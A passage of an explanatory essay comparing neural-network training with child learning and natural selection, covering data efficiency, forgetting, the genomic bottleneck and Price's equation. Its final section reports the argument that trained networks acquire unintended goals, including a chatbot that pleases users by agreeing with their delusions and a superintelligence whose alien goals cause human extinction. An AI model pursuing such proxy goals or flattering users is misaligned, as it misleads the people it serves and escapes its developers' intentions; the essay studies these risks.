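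*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest full results. In the 100-million-word track, no entry beat the previous year's winner on average across the language tasks. Some models nevertheless came close to a Llama model with 70 billion weights on BLiMP, a grammar test, so the extra data used to train large models seems to improve basic grammar little. It matters more for meaning and knowledge. All the entries fell short of people on GLUE, a set of comprehension tasks, and *Baby Scale* (2026) reports that as data grew, models trained on transcripts of children's daily lives improved acceptably in grammar but less in meaning and knowledge of the world. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth round, which adds a track in English, Dutch and Chinese.

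Children also get faster at learning words, but models apparently don't. Frank used parents' reports of which words 1,841 children could say, in three languages. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with age raised to the power κ (kappa). If every word heard counted equally, κ would be 1, but his estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. If a child has an even chance of saying "spoon" at 20 months, a κ of 1 would put the chance at 52 per cent at 22 months, and a κ of 10.6 would put it at 73 per cent. Frank also trained GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their κ values were around 1.

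Part of this acceleration may come from children getting better at speaking, since parents reported the words their children said rather than the words they understood. Frank suggests that children also learn faster because their memory and processing speed mature, and because the words and grammar they already know help them work out new ones. Innate structure may also give them a head start. Large models can learn a word from one definition through in-context learning, but Charpentier and colleagues could not get in-context learning to work reliably at BabyLM's scale. They cite earlier work in which the circuits behind it formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

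### Power, speed and number of units

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, although estimates differ by several watts. One Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train language models, can draw 700 watts, and developers train large models on thousands of chips. Over 20 years, a brain uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3, a small model by current standards, took 1,287 megawatt-hours, or about 370 times as much.

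The energy comparison changes after training, because one trained model can answer millions of people, while every person has to learn afresh. Google reported in 2025 that its median text request to Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours, which a brain uses in 43 seconds. If a person needs ten minutes to write the same answer, the brain alone uses over 3 watt-hours, more than ten times as much. Google measured its figure itself, and the figure excludes training and is a poor guide to the energy used by agents that work for hours on one task.

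Frederico Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons per human brain in 2009, from only four brains, and Bente Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated in 2003 that the neocortex has about 150 trillion synapses. A language model with a trillion weights would have less than a hundredth as many connections. But its hardware is far faster. Chips complete over a billion steps a second, while neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second and most cortical neurons average far less. A chip uses this speed to calculate many units in turn with the same circuits. It uses much of its energy fetching weights from memory, whereas a synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it.

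Richard Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed want to build a trillion-parameter system that keeps learning on 20 watts. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview about their new company, Oak Lab, Javed concedes that this is impossible with current memory technology. Sutton expects efficiency to double every 18 months, a hundredfold gain in ten years. At that rate, reaching 20 watts in ten years would require a system that can do the same on 2,000 watts today, and neither of them cites one.

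### How many artificial units make a neuron?

Comparing counts of neurons and artificial units treats one neuron as equivalent to one unit. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this by training a network to imitate a detailed computer model of one neuron, a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of the cortex. The network received the same incoming spikes as the simulated cell and had to predict the cell's voltage and output spikes to the millisecond.

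An artificial network needed seven layers to imitate the simulated neuron accurately, although four layers did almost as well. According to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, the seven-layer network had 9.2 million trainable parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the researchers' own institute, gives the size as 600 to 900 artificial units for one neuron. When Beniaguev and colleagues removed the NMDA receptors from the simulated cell, a much shallower network was enough, so these receptors account for much of the difficulty.

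The number of parameters needed to imitate a neuron depends on the design of the imitating network, so the result does not give a neuron's true size. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) imitated the same simulated cell to the same standard with far fewer parameters. A standard recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, needed 266,000. A design with slowly fading memory variables, loosely modelled on a neuron, needed 53,000, and a version that first grouped neighbouring inputs into branches needed 8,000. The cell has 1,278 inputs, so the smallest imitation has about six parameters per input, compared with about 7,000 in the original imitation and one in an ordinary artificial unit.

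Most of the original 9.2 million parameters were therefore needed because that type of network is poorly suited to imitating a neuron. But a weighted sum passed through a nonlinear function is still not enough, since Spieler and colleagues needed about 20 memory variables and a strongly nonlinear combination of inputs. Both studies imitated a cell whose synapses did not change, so neither measured how complex a network would have to be to learn as a neuron does.

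### Forgetting and replay

When a network learns one task and then another, training on the second often destroys what it learned from the first. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even in a single unit. Suppose the unit predicts how good a fruit is to eat from two inputs, redness and a sweet smell, each 1 if present and 0 if absent. Both weights start at 0.

- In the first task, red fruit that smells sweet is worth 2. Gradient descent raises both weights equally, and each ends at 1.
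- In the second task, red fruit with no smell is worth 0. Only the redness input is active, so its weight falls to 0 and the other stays at 1.
- The unit now values red, sweet-smelling fruit at 1 instead of 2.

Weights of 0 and 2 would solve both tasks, but training on the second task alone doesn't raise the smell weight to 2. If the tasks alternate, the unit approaches this solution, and its value for the first fruit after each round is 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2. In a large network, where many tasks share most of the weights, learning a new task can erase an earlier one almost completely. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 that a network that had learned to add one to a number lost the skill soon after it began training to add two.

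Animals forget too, but seldom so abruptly. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals avoid the problem by having two learning systems, a theory known as complementary learning systems. In this theory, the hippocampus stores a new experience quickly and uses different sets of cells for similar experiences, so that they interfere little with each other. Later, especially during sleep, it replays these memories among older ones, and the cortex changes slightly each time. Mixing new memories with old ones protects earlier learning, as alternating the tasks did in the fruit example.

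Evidence from damaged and disrupted brains supports the division of labour between the hippocampus and the cortex. After surgeons removed most of Henry Molaison's hippocampus on both sides in 1953, he could hardly form new memories of events but kept many old ones. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity that accompany replay in sleeping rats, and the rats took longer to learn where food was in a maze. But the cortex can sometimes learn quickly. Dorothy Tse and colleagues found in 2007 that rats that already knew which flavours belonged to which places could learn new pairs in one trial, and could remember them two days later without the hippocampus. New information that fits existing knowledge may need little replay.

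### Continual learning in language models

Most language models in 2026 avoid forgetting by not learning after release. Products make up for this by storing notes about a user and adding them to the model's input. Javed cites the coding company Cursor as an exception, which updates some of its models with user data after collecting a large batch from many people. He says an update from a single example would damage the model's earlier knowledge.

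Developers can manage forgetting if they keep the old data. Adam Ibrahim and colleagues reported in 2024 that models with up to 10 billion weights could continue training on new text, mixed with some of the old, and do about as well as models retrained on all the data. This form of replay helps a company that updates a model every few months, but it helps much less when a model is supposed to learn something lasting from one conversation.

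Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change on a new example, and keep adding units with random weights. He and his colleagues published the second part in 2024 as continual backpropagation, but their experiments mainly addressed networks' gradual loss of the ability to learn new tasks. Replacing little-used units preserved that ability over a long series of tasks, but a network that can learn new tasks can still forget old ones. Javed adds that the full method would require training a new foundation model from scratch, so its effect on large language models is still unknown.

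### Acting and predicting

Animals influence what they learn from. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised pairs of kittens in darkness except for sessions in a carousel, where one kitten walked and its movements carried the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only those that walked learned to use sight to guide their movements. The carried kittens caught up after some days of moving freely.

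Infants also choose what to investigate. In a 2015 study by Aimee Stahl and Lisa Feigenson, 11-month-olds who saw a toy seem to pass through a wall tended to bang it, while those who saw it seem to float tended to drop it, as if to test the rule it had broken. Hunger, pain and curiosity direct an animal's exploration towards things that matter to it.

In pre-training, a language model's predictions have no effect on the text that comes next, which makes cause and effect harder to learn. For example, someone who knows only that people with umbrellas get wet more often can't tell whether umbrellas are the cause, but could find out by leaving their own umbrella at home on random days. Text does contain the results of other people's experiments. In post-training, models also write answers, run programs and receive scores, though developers choose the tasks and how they are scored.

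Sutton argues that no animal learns by supervised learning, because nobody can show it how to move its muscles. When his interviewer objects that children learn answers at school, he replies that a pupil who hears "Paris" must still discover which mouth movements produce the word. He is right about actions, but the contrast between animals and supervised learners is weaker for prediction. An animal that predicts what will happen next can compare its prediction with what does happen, and several theories of the cortex rely on that signal.

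### Ability and efficiency

Sutton estimates that skilled use of language makes up 20 or 25 per cent of intelligence. He also argues that the world is too large and changeable for any training set to cover, so a mind has to keep learning wherever it is. He thinks current systems most lack the ability to learn a model of the world and then plan with it. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Google DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of chess and Go in 2019 and planned with it. Javed narrows the claim to planning with concepts the system has discovered itself, which is harder to refute and to test.

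LeCun goes further and calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as quoted in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (Alliancy, 2026). One of his older arguments is that if every word has an independent 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable error, a 500-word answer has less than a 1 per cent chance (0.99^500) of being correct. The conclusion follows, but the assumption is poor because models can notice a mistake and correct it later in the same text.

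The opposing argument is that a machine can match what an animal does without using the same mechanism, as an aeroplane gets thrust without flapping. The best recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions, in which the player must discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent among leading models at the test's release in March 2026. On 3 September, its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave that model's score as 62.7 per cent.

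The foundation obtained that score with its standard harness, the software that passes a game to the model and carries out its moves. On the same day, the model scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what stays in the model's input. The lower score is the fair one for comparison with other models. Either score is strong evidence that a system can learn from experience without changing its weights, since the model adapts to each game through its input alone. The 37-point gap also suggests that the score depends heavily on how the system stores what has happened. Short games do not test whether the system can build up knowledge over months.

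OpenAI provided newer evidence from mathematics on 6 October 2026, when it published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs that a computer can check, though OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors. If most of the manuscripts are correct, LeCun's arithmetic will be hard to defend. They would not contradict Sutton's view, because he already treats mathematics as a separate case, in which the rules are known in advance and a system does not have to learn how its world works.

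Much of what researchers have measured concerns efficiency. A model that needs 100,000 times as many words as a child can still write well if that much text exists. Inefficiency limits ability when the data run out, and the usual scaling law can help estimate when that might happen. In this law, the part of a model's error due to limited data is proportional to 1/D^β, where D is the number of training tokens. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues estimated β at about 0.28 in 2022, so halving this part of the error takes about 12 times as much data. Starting from 10 trillion tokens, the first halving needs about 120 trillion and the second about 1,400 trillion. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that all public human text comes to about 300 trillion tokens, which would be enough for the first halving but not the second.

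Developers therefore also train models on text written by other models, on problems with checkable answers, and in simulated worlds. Sutton calls synthetic data a big mistake because any simulation is tiny compared with the world. Javed adds that human experts have to decide which data are good. Their interviewer points to self-driving cars that learned largely in simulation, and Javed answers that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators and correct them against real roads. That makes simulation expensive, but a company may be willing to pay for it in the case of driving.

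Some kinds of experience are scarce no matter how much a developer spends, such as examples of one user's habits or of how one robot's worn motors behave. A machine that needs thousands of examples cannot learn such things from the few that exist unless its earlier training has prepared it to adapt quickly. In-context learning already allows this kind of adaptation within a single session, but retaining a lesson for years requires either reliable stored notes or weights that can change without erasing what the machine has already learned.

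## What in the training of a network corresponds to evolution?

A network's need for data seems less wasteful when compared with evolution than with a childhood, but the comparison with evolution makes sense only if some part of training does what evolution did for animals. AI researchers disagree about which part does, and their answers affect their conclusions about how suddenly machine abilities could grow and what goals trained networks will have.

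### Pre-training as evolution

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, calls pre-training "crappy evolution" in his interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025). He argues that a zebra runs after its mother within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how, so evolution must have built in the ability. Artificial networks usually start with random weights, and Karpathy says he doesn't know how to rerun evolution to give them a better start. Pre-training on internet text is the practical substitute. It gives the network enough knowledge and ability for reinforcement learning to build on.

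In an earlier post, which MarketNews reprinted, Karpathy describes pre-training as one possible solution to the "cold start problem". A program that learns only from rewards has nothing to learn from until it earns one. He met this problem at OpenAI while working on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agent pressed keys more or less at random and hardly ever earned a reward. Today's computer-using agents start from a pre-trained language model.

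Patel also likened in-context learning to learning over a lifetime. In both cases, a slow process builds a system that then learns quickly by other means. Karpathy answered, "I don't fully agree with that", because in-context learning might itself involve a kind of gradient descent. He was referring to experiments in which a transformer, the network design behind most language models, is given a list of points on a line and has to predict the next one. In 2022 Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed that one layer of a simplified transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent on such examples without changing its weights, and that training on the task often produced something close to this.

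A bigger problem for Patel's version is that animals can keep what they learn for years, whereas a model loses what it learns in context when the conversation ends. Elsewhere in the interview, Karpathy uses a different analogy, comparing the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the current input to working memory. Patel's figures fit this analogy. A Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, can store only about 0.07 bits per token of its training text in its weights, but it stores about 320 kilobytes for each token of its current input, some 35 million times as much. In this analogy, pre-training corresponds to the reading a person has done in their lifetime, not to evolution.

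Patel also argues that evolution gives animals an algorithm for finding knowledge, while pre-training gives a network the knowledge itself. Karpathy replies that during pre-training a network picks up facts but also develops internal procedures for recognising and completing patterns, and that these procedures make in-context learning possible. He would like to remove much of the factual knowledge and keep the procedures, because he suspects that models rely too heavily on what they remember.

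In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Zvi Mowshowitz disputes Patel's claim about evolution and thinks it provides a lot of knowledge, or at least the seeds of it, using remarkably few bits. Research on burrowing mice supports him. Oldfield mice dig long burrows with an escape tunnel, while deer mice dig short ones without. Both still dig their species' burrow after generations in laboratory cages. Hopi Hoekstra's laboratory crossed the two species and reported in 2013 that a few regions of the genome accounted for much of the difference, including one that affected whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel.

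### Research as evolution

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) compares a whole training run to a single lifetime. Evolution involves learning at two levels, within each animal's life and across generations. A human brain making two updates a second would make about 1.2 billion in 20 years. When an animal dies, what it learned is lost except for what it taught others, and differences in reproduction slightly change the genes of the next generation.

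In AI, the equivalent of that slow outer level would be a search over network designs and training settings that tests each candidate with a full training run. Developers do some searching of this kind, but Pope doubts that all the tuning behind GPT-4 used even as much computation as its final training run.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, argued for a similar mapping in 2021. He compares the genome to the code that researchers write to set up a learning system, and the trained weights to an adult brain. He expects people to write the learning algorithm themselves, because an automated search would need a long period of learning to test each candidate, and each test would provide little information.

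Pope uses this mapping to challenge a prediction about AI. Human abilities grew enormously in a very short time by evolutionary standards, and some writers on AI safety expect a similar jump, which they call the sharp left turn, as AI systems improve. Pope attributes the human jump to culture. For most of evolution, nearly everything an animal learned was lost when it died. If people pass on even one ten-thousandth of what they learn, on his figures culture advances about 100,000 times faster than the genome. AI developers have no similar gain available, because they already spend most of their computation on the training run and keep the result. Pope still thinks AI progress could speed up for other reasons, for example if AI systems do AI research.

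The 100,000 figure assumes that one update in a brain achieves at least as much as one generation of natural selection, which nobody has measured. But the argument depends only on a large gap between the two speeds, and the gap would still be large if the figure were much smaller.

Comparing training to a lifetime works less well at the start of life, because an untrained network has random weights while a newborn zebra can already run. Unlike natural selection, researchers change their designs on purpose and test relatively few of them.

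Some AI systems have two levels of learning. In model-agnostic meta-learning, an outer loop adjusts a network's starting weights so that a short inner loop of training on a new task works well. Pope notes that later researchers could remove almost all of the inner loop's computation, or the whole inner loop, and get about the same performance. The outer loop seems to have found features already useful for the new tasks, which left little for the network to learn in the inner loop. A two-level design therefore doesn't guarantee that the outer level will produce a better learner.

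### Ghosts and animals

Karpathy is wary of comparing language models to animals. In a post that lnebres quotes in *speaking with ghosts*, he calls the models ghosts, "a kind of statistical distillation of humanity's documents". Natural selection shaped animals to survive and reproduce, whereas pre-training shapes a language model to imitate what people have written.

Pope's account of culture helps explain why this doesn't fit either mapping. People pass on what they have learned to the next generation through culture, not through the genome. A child receives some of this knowledge through years of teaching, but a language model trains directly on a large part of the written record. It can generate an explanation of how vaccines work, although neither it nor any earlier version had to survive a disease.

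Karpathy compares pre-training to evolution because both produce a useful starting point, and he calls the models ghosts because of where their contents come from. The ghost image fits a pre-trained model better than a finished agent, because post-training adds skills that the model learns by trial and error. Karpathy thinks developers can and should make the ghosts more like animals over time.

### A place between evolution and learning

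In a February 2026 interview with Patel (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, placed pre-training between evolution and human learning. He was trying to explain why models need trillions of words in pre-training but adapt well to new material in a long input. People get many of their expectations about the world from evolution, while a model starts from random weights, so its training has to supply some of what evolution gave people. He put reinforcement learning in the same position, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning.

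The neuroscientist Anthony Zador had made a similar point in *A critique of pure learning* (2019). He argued that optimising an artificial network has to accomplish what both evolution and learning accomplish in animals, where "learning" refers only to changes within a lifetime.

Patel asked Amodei why companies build training environments for particular programs, such as Slack, if models can learn during use. Amodei replied that the purpose is breadth, as it was in pre-training. GPT-1 trained on a narrow range of fiction and generalised poorly. GPT-2 trained on varied web text and could, for example, continue a list of house sizes and prices roughly as if it had fitted a line to them.

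The intermediate position avoids the most obvious mismatches, but it predicts little. It explains why pre-training needs more data than a child does, but it would fit equally well if models needed a hundred times as much data, or a hundredth as much.

### The genomic bottleneck

Evolution and pre-training differ greatly in how much information they pass on. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds, so it takes 2 bits to record, and the whole genome takes 6 billion bits, or 0.75 gigabytes. (Patel's figure of three gigabytes in the Karpathy interview would require a whole byte for each pair.) The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so even if the entire genome were used to specify them, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

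A list of where every synapse leads would need about 36 bits per synapse, enough to pick out one of 86 billion neurons. The whole list would run to about 3.6 million billion bits, or 600,000 times the genome's capacity. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. It doesn't apply to the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, because a list of those would take up only a tiny fraction of its genome.

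Human genes must therefore specify rules for growing a brain, and many cells can follow the same rule. Erden (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, explains that the genome encodes processes that cells carry out during development. Some genes control other genes and can start a program of growth, so a small change to one of them can have a large effect. In one experiment, changing the control of eye development made fruit flies grow fairly complete eye-like structures on their wings. The genome also doesn't have to specify every connection correctly, because developing brains produce too many synapses and later remove the weaker ones.

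The table compares the genome with some things that AI researchers have matched to it. The wiring list uses the 36 bits above. The model is the size of the Llama model that Patel mentioned, at 16 bits per weight. Nanochat, Karpathy's minimal version of ChatGPT, has about 8,000 lines of code according to Mowshowitz, and the estimate assumes 50 characters per line.

| Stored information | Gigabytes |
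|---|---|
| Where each of the brain's synapses leads | about 450,000 |
| Weights of a 70-billion-weight model | 140 |
| Human genome | 0.75 |
| Code of nanochat | about 0.0004 |

The genome is a poor match for a trained model in size. A copy of a model inherits every weight, as if a child were born with its parent's adult brain. The genome is more like the training code, since both are small compared with what they produce and specify how to build a learner. But code like nanochat's contains almost no knowledge about the world, while a mouse's genome contains enough for it to dig a burrow.

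Pre-training does compress information at an earlier point. The weights can hold only 0.07 bits per token of training text, too little to store the text word for word, so the network has to find regularities in it. Zador argued that the genomic bottleneck has a similar benefit, because wiring rules simple enough to fit in the genome are more likely to be general.

### Experiments with inheritance

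In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this idea by forcing artificial networks through a bottleneck. They gave every unit a label made of ones and zeros. A second, much smaller network stood for the genome. It took the labels of two units and produced the weight of the connection between them.

For example, suppose two layers of 1,000 units have a million connections between them. Ten binary digits are enough to label each unit in a layer, so a "genome" network that takes one label from each layer needs 20 inputs. With 50 intermediate units and one output, it has 20 × 50 + 50 = 1,050 weights and could generate the weights of all million connections. This is a compression of about 950 times, but the generated weights would follow a pattern and could not match an arbitrary set of a million weights.

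Shuvaev and colleagues compressed standard networks by several orders of magnitude. The networks rebuilt from the compressed form could perform nearly as well as fully trained ones before any further training. For complex tasks, but not for simple ones, they also adapted better to new tasks and data. This is good evidence that innate ability can fit through a narrow bottleneck and that the compression can help later learning. The experiment does not show that evolution could find such a compressed form, because the researchers found it by gradient descent.

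Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, kept inheritance and learning apart. They object that earlier models of brain evolution let networks pass learned weights to their offspring, which animals cannot do. In their own experiment, each generation went through these steps:

- Every network in the population trained briefly on a task by gradient descent.
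- The researchers scored each network on its performance after this training.
- The best networks became parents. Their offspring received the weights that the parents had started with, plus random noise, and nothing that the parents had learned.

Selection therefore favoured starting weights from which a network could learn well. Biologists call the idea behind this the Baldwin effect. The ability to learn affects which genes spread, even though the learned behaviour is not inherited.

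On a pole-balancing task, 2,000 generations of this method produced networks that kept the pole up for about 5 time steps, no better than untrained ones. An ordinary genetic algorithm, which selects networks without letting them learn, reached the maximum of 1,000 steps, as did gradient descent alone. The unsuccessful networks still behaved differently from untrained ones, with an overall spread of actions close to that of the networks from the ordinary genetic algorithm.

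The benefit appeared on another task, in which networks had to learn the attributes of various plants and animals. Evolving the networks for 4,000 generations did not lower their error before training. But when Midler and Pan Vazquez trained them fully by gradient descent, the evolved networks reached the target in 148 passes through the data, compared with 1,597 for networks without an evolutionary history. Ordinary networks learn to separate plants from animals before they separate birds from fish, but the evolved networks learned the distinctions at every level at about the same time.

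This supports Patel's view that evolution can supply an ability to learn without supplying the knowledge. However, the evolved networks trained on the same task that selection had used, so they may have inherited weights that suited this task and not a general ability to learn. Testing them on new tasks would show which. It also took thousands of generations of training to save about 1,450 passes, whereas in evolution countless later animals benefited from such a long process. The experiment also had no genomic bottleneck, since each offspring inherited a value for every weight.

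### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

All these mappings treat natural selection and gradient descent as different processes that may play similar roles. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, argues that gradient descent is itself a kind of selection, although it needs no population or reproduction. By his definition, cumulative selection occurs when a system's features vary randomly, some of its states last longer than others, and each state lasts about as long as the states just before it.

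His example is a lock with 23 letter wheels that must show a particular phrase. Spinning all the wheels at random once a second would take around 10^25 years to produce it. If each wheel stays fixed once it shows the right letter, the search takes about ten minutes, even if the letters have to be found one at a time. There is only one lock, so no population is involved.

Arthur thinks network training meets the same conditions. The weights vary partly at random because each step uses a random sample of the training data. Weights far from their best values change quickly, while weights near their best values hardly change and so last longer. A small learning rate keeps the weights similar from one step to the next.

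He recognises the objection that these changes are not random, because the gradient directs them, and replies that selective breeding is also directed. But breeders choose among variants that arose by chance, most of which are of no use to them. Gradient descent calculates which way to change every weight, so it has no failed variants to discard.

Erden sees a different kind of selection in training. A large network starts with many varied random weights, and gradient descent strengthens the useful ones and weakens the rest. Unlike evolution, this process cannot produce new variation on top of what it has already built. Training on a new task therefore affects the whole network, which Erden connects with networks' tendency to lose old skills.

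### From selection to a gradient step

The mathematical connection is more precise than these comparisons. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how selection changes the average of a trait in a population. If offspring resemble their parents on average, then:

change in mean trait = covariance of trait and fitness / mean fitness

Fitness here means the number of surviving offspring. To get the covariance, we multiply each individual's difference from the mean trait value by its difference from the mean fitness, then average the products. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring.

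We can check this with the beetles from the opening section. Brown beetles have a trait value of 1 and green ones 0, so the mean is the share of brown beetles, 0.01. Brown beetles have a fitness of 1.1 and green ones 1, so mean fitness is 1.001. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00099, and the share rises by 0.00099 / 1.001, or about 0.00099. Counting offspring directly gives the same new share, 0.01 × 1.1 / 1.001 = 0.01099.

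Now take a trait that varies continuously, such as body size, in a population where everyone is close to the mean *m*. The variance *V* is the average squared difference from the mean.

- Over such a narrow range, fitness is nearly a straight line: fitness of *x* ≈ fitness at *m* + slope × (*x* − *m*).
- The first term is the same for everyone, so it adds nothing to the covariance. The second contributes slope × *V*.
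- Mean fitness is close to the fitness at *m*, so Price's equation becomes: change in mean ≈ *V* × slope / fitness at *m*.
- The slope of a function divided by its value is the slope of its logarithm.

The result is:

change in mean ≈ variance × gradient of log fitness

A step of gradient descent has the same form, with the variance as the learning rate and negative log fitness as the error.

Suppose a trait *x* has log fitness −*x*²/2, so its best value is 0. The trait has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution in the population, with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.01. The gradient of log fitness is −*x*, which is −1 at the mean, so the gradient step gives a new mean of 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. The exact new mean is 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 0.9901, so the approximation is very good. It fails if the variance is 1, because the gradient step then gives a new mean of 0, while the exact value is 1 / (1 + 1)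 = 0.5.

Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, points out that a normally distributed population, however wide, exactly follows the gradient of the logarithm of its mean fitness. Averaging over the population smooths the fitness curve. In the example, the gradient becomes −*m* / (1 + *V*), which gives the correct answer for both variances.

Selection also reduces the variation that drives it. After one generation, the variance in the narrow population has fallen from 0.01 to 0.0099. Without new variation, the mean would take 100 generations to fall to 0.5, while gradient descent with a constant learning rate of 0.01 would take 69 steps. Mutation that adds about 0.0001 to the variance in each generation would keep the variance at 0.01.

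When there are many traits, the variance becomes a table that also records which traits vary together. Selection for longer legs will make arms longer too if individuals with long legs tend to have long arms. A trait that doesn't vary won't change, however much a change would help. Ordinary gradient descent has neither restriction and changes every weight whose slope isn't zero.

Some training methods do adjust their steps with a table of this kind, and Grimmer argues that many of them are already compatible with evolutionary dynamics. They need random noise of a particular size to count as faithful simulations of evolution. This noise represents chance changes in the part of the population that the simulation follows. Adam, a widely used training method, also needs a change to how it builds up momentum from earlier steps.

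### What the equivalence leaves out

The derivation ignores drift, the random change that comes from having a limited number of offspring. If only 100 individuals survive in the example, chance will typically move the mean by about the square root of 0.01/100, which is 0.01, as large as the change due to selection. In a population of 10,000, the random change would be a tenth as large. Training also has randomness, but it comes from sampling data and need not have the same size or pattern.

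The environment may also change. If the best value in the example moved from 0 to 2, the gradient at 1 would reverse and the population would start to move the other way. Grimmer allows for this by letting the relation between traits and fitness differ from one generation to the next, but his proof does not cover cases in which fitness depends on the rest of the population. For example, when males are rare, parents who have more sons tend to have more grandchildren, but this advantage disappears as sons become common. The population therefore changes its own fitness gradient, whereas in pre-training the text stays the same whatever the network predicts.

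Grimmer's proof also assumes that each offspring inherits one parent's whole genome, apart from mutations. Sexual reproduction recombines two parents' genomes, which can break up genes that work well only in combination but can also bring together useful genes from different individuals. In a simple model by the physicist David MacKay, a population without recombination gains about one good gene per generation, while a population with it can gain about the square root of the number of genes, or around 100 if there are 10,000 genes. Ordinary training works on a single network and has no counterpart to recombination.

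Selection also supplies much less information per step. If half of a population survives, the share of any variant can at most double, which is one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question. A variant that starts in one of 1,024 individuals therefore needs at least ten rounds to take over. Backpropagation gives a separate value for every weight, or 70 billion values in the Llama example. These values are noisy and partly redundant, so they aren't 70 billion independent facts. But finding them by trial and error would take at least one test per weight, while backpropagation takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once.

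One advantage of a population over a gradient calculated at a single point is that it can cross regions of equal fitness. Grimmer describes a maze in which all positions in the corridors are equally fit, the walls are fatal, and fitness is higher beyond the exit. A single network following the gradient would never move inside a corridor, because the gradient there is zero. A large population spreads along the corridors through mutation until some of its members get out.

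Even a perfect match between selection steps and pre-training steps would not settle which mapping is right, because the steps change different things. Selection changes a genome, which then produces a brain that learns for a lifetime before selection acts again. Pre-training changes the weights that developers will use, with no separate lifetime of learning between steps. The closest match to evolution in machine learning is therefore the method of Midler and Pan Vazquez, or meta-learning, where the outer loop scores starting weights by what a network can do after it has learned. Developers mainly use a different method to train large language models.

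## Does the gap between human goals and genetic fitness predict what trained networks will pursue?

The most influential argument from evolution to machines is about goals. People descend from ancestors who left many copies of their genes, yet they use contraception. Some writers on AI conclude from this that networks will also end up with goals their developers did not intend. A goal here means whatever a system works towards across many situations, even when its usual methods fail. The argument's biological measure is inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in spreading its genes, including through its effect on relatives' reproduction.

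### The argument

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave the argument its standard technical form in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They considered training that produces a network which itself searches for ways to reach some objective. The objective by which training scores the network may differ from the one the network searches by, and human evolution was one of their examples. Yudkowsky had already asked, in *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), why a process that counts only gene copies would produce brains that invent condoms. He and Nate Soares made the comparison central to chapter 4 of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and extended it in an online supplement, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*. In outline, the argument runs:

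1. Natural selection favoured genes that raised inclusive genetic fitness.
2. People came to want things that went along with fitness in their ancestors' surroundings, such as sex and sweet food, and did not come to want fitness itself.
3. New technology separated the two. Contraception allows sex without children, and factories make food that is sweet but unhealthy. People kept pursuing what they wanted.
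4. Network training also selects on behaviour, whatever inside the network produces that behaviour.
5. A capable network will therefore want things that merely went along with good scores in training, and will pursue them when new options separate them from what its developers intended.

Yudkowsky and Soares explain the second premise with squirrels. A squirrel could in principle store nuts because it understood that winter was coming and that it would need food to survive and reproduce. An urge to bury nuts requires a much simpler brain, so it could evolve long before that understanding did. Similarly, connecting a taste for sugar to an existing reward system is a much smaller change than building in an idea of nutrition. Hubinger and colleagues add that simple goals are also easier to use. A baby that wanted fitness would have to work out how stubbing its toe affects its number of descendants,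 which is harder than just avoiding pain.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare two goals a chatbot might learn: helping people and pleasing them. Much of the training data fits both goals equally well, because people often approve of answers that help them. The goals conflict when, for example, a user wants the chatbot to agree with their delusions.

The argument can support a weak conclusion or a strong one. The weak conclusion is that training a system to behave in some way does not guarantee that it acquires the matching goal. The strong conclusion is that the resulting goals will be alien to people and harmful. Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strong conclusion. They expect a superintelligence to pursue something that looks pointless to us, with human extinction as a side effect. The essay *The Evolution Argument Sucks* attacks the argument at length but accepts the weak conclusion.

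### Goal misgeneralisation

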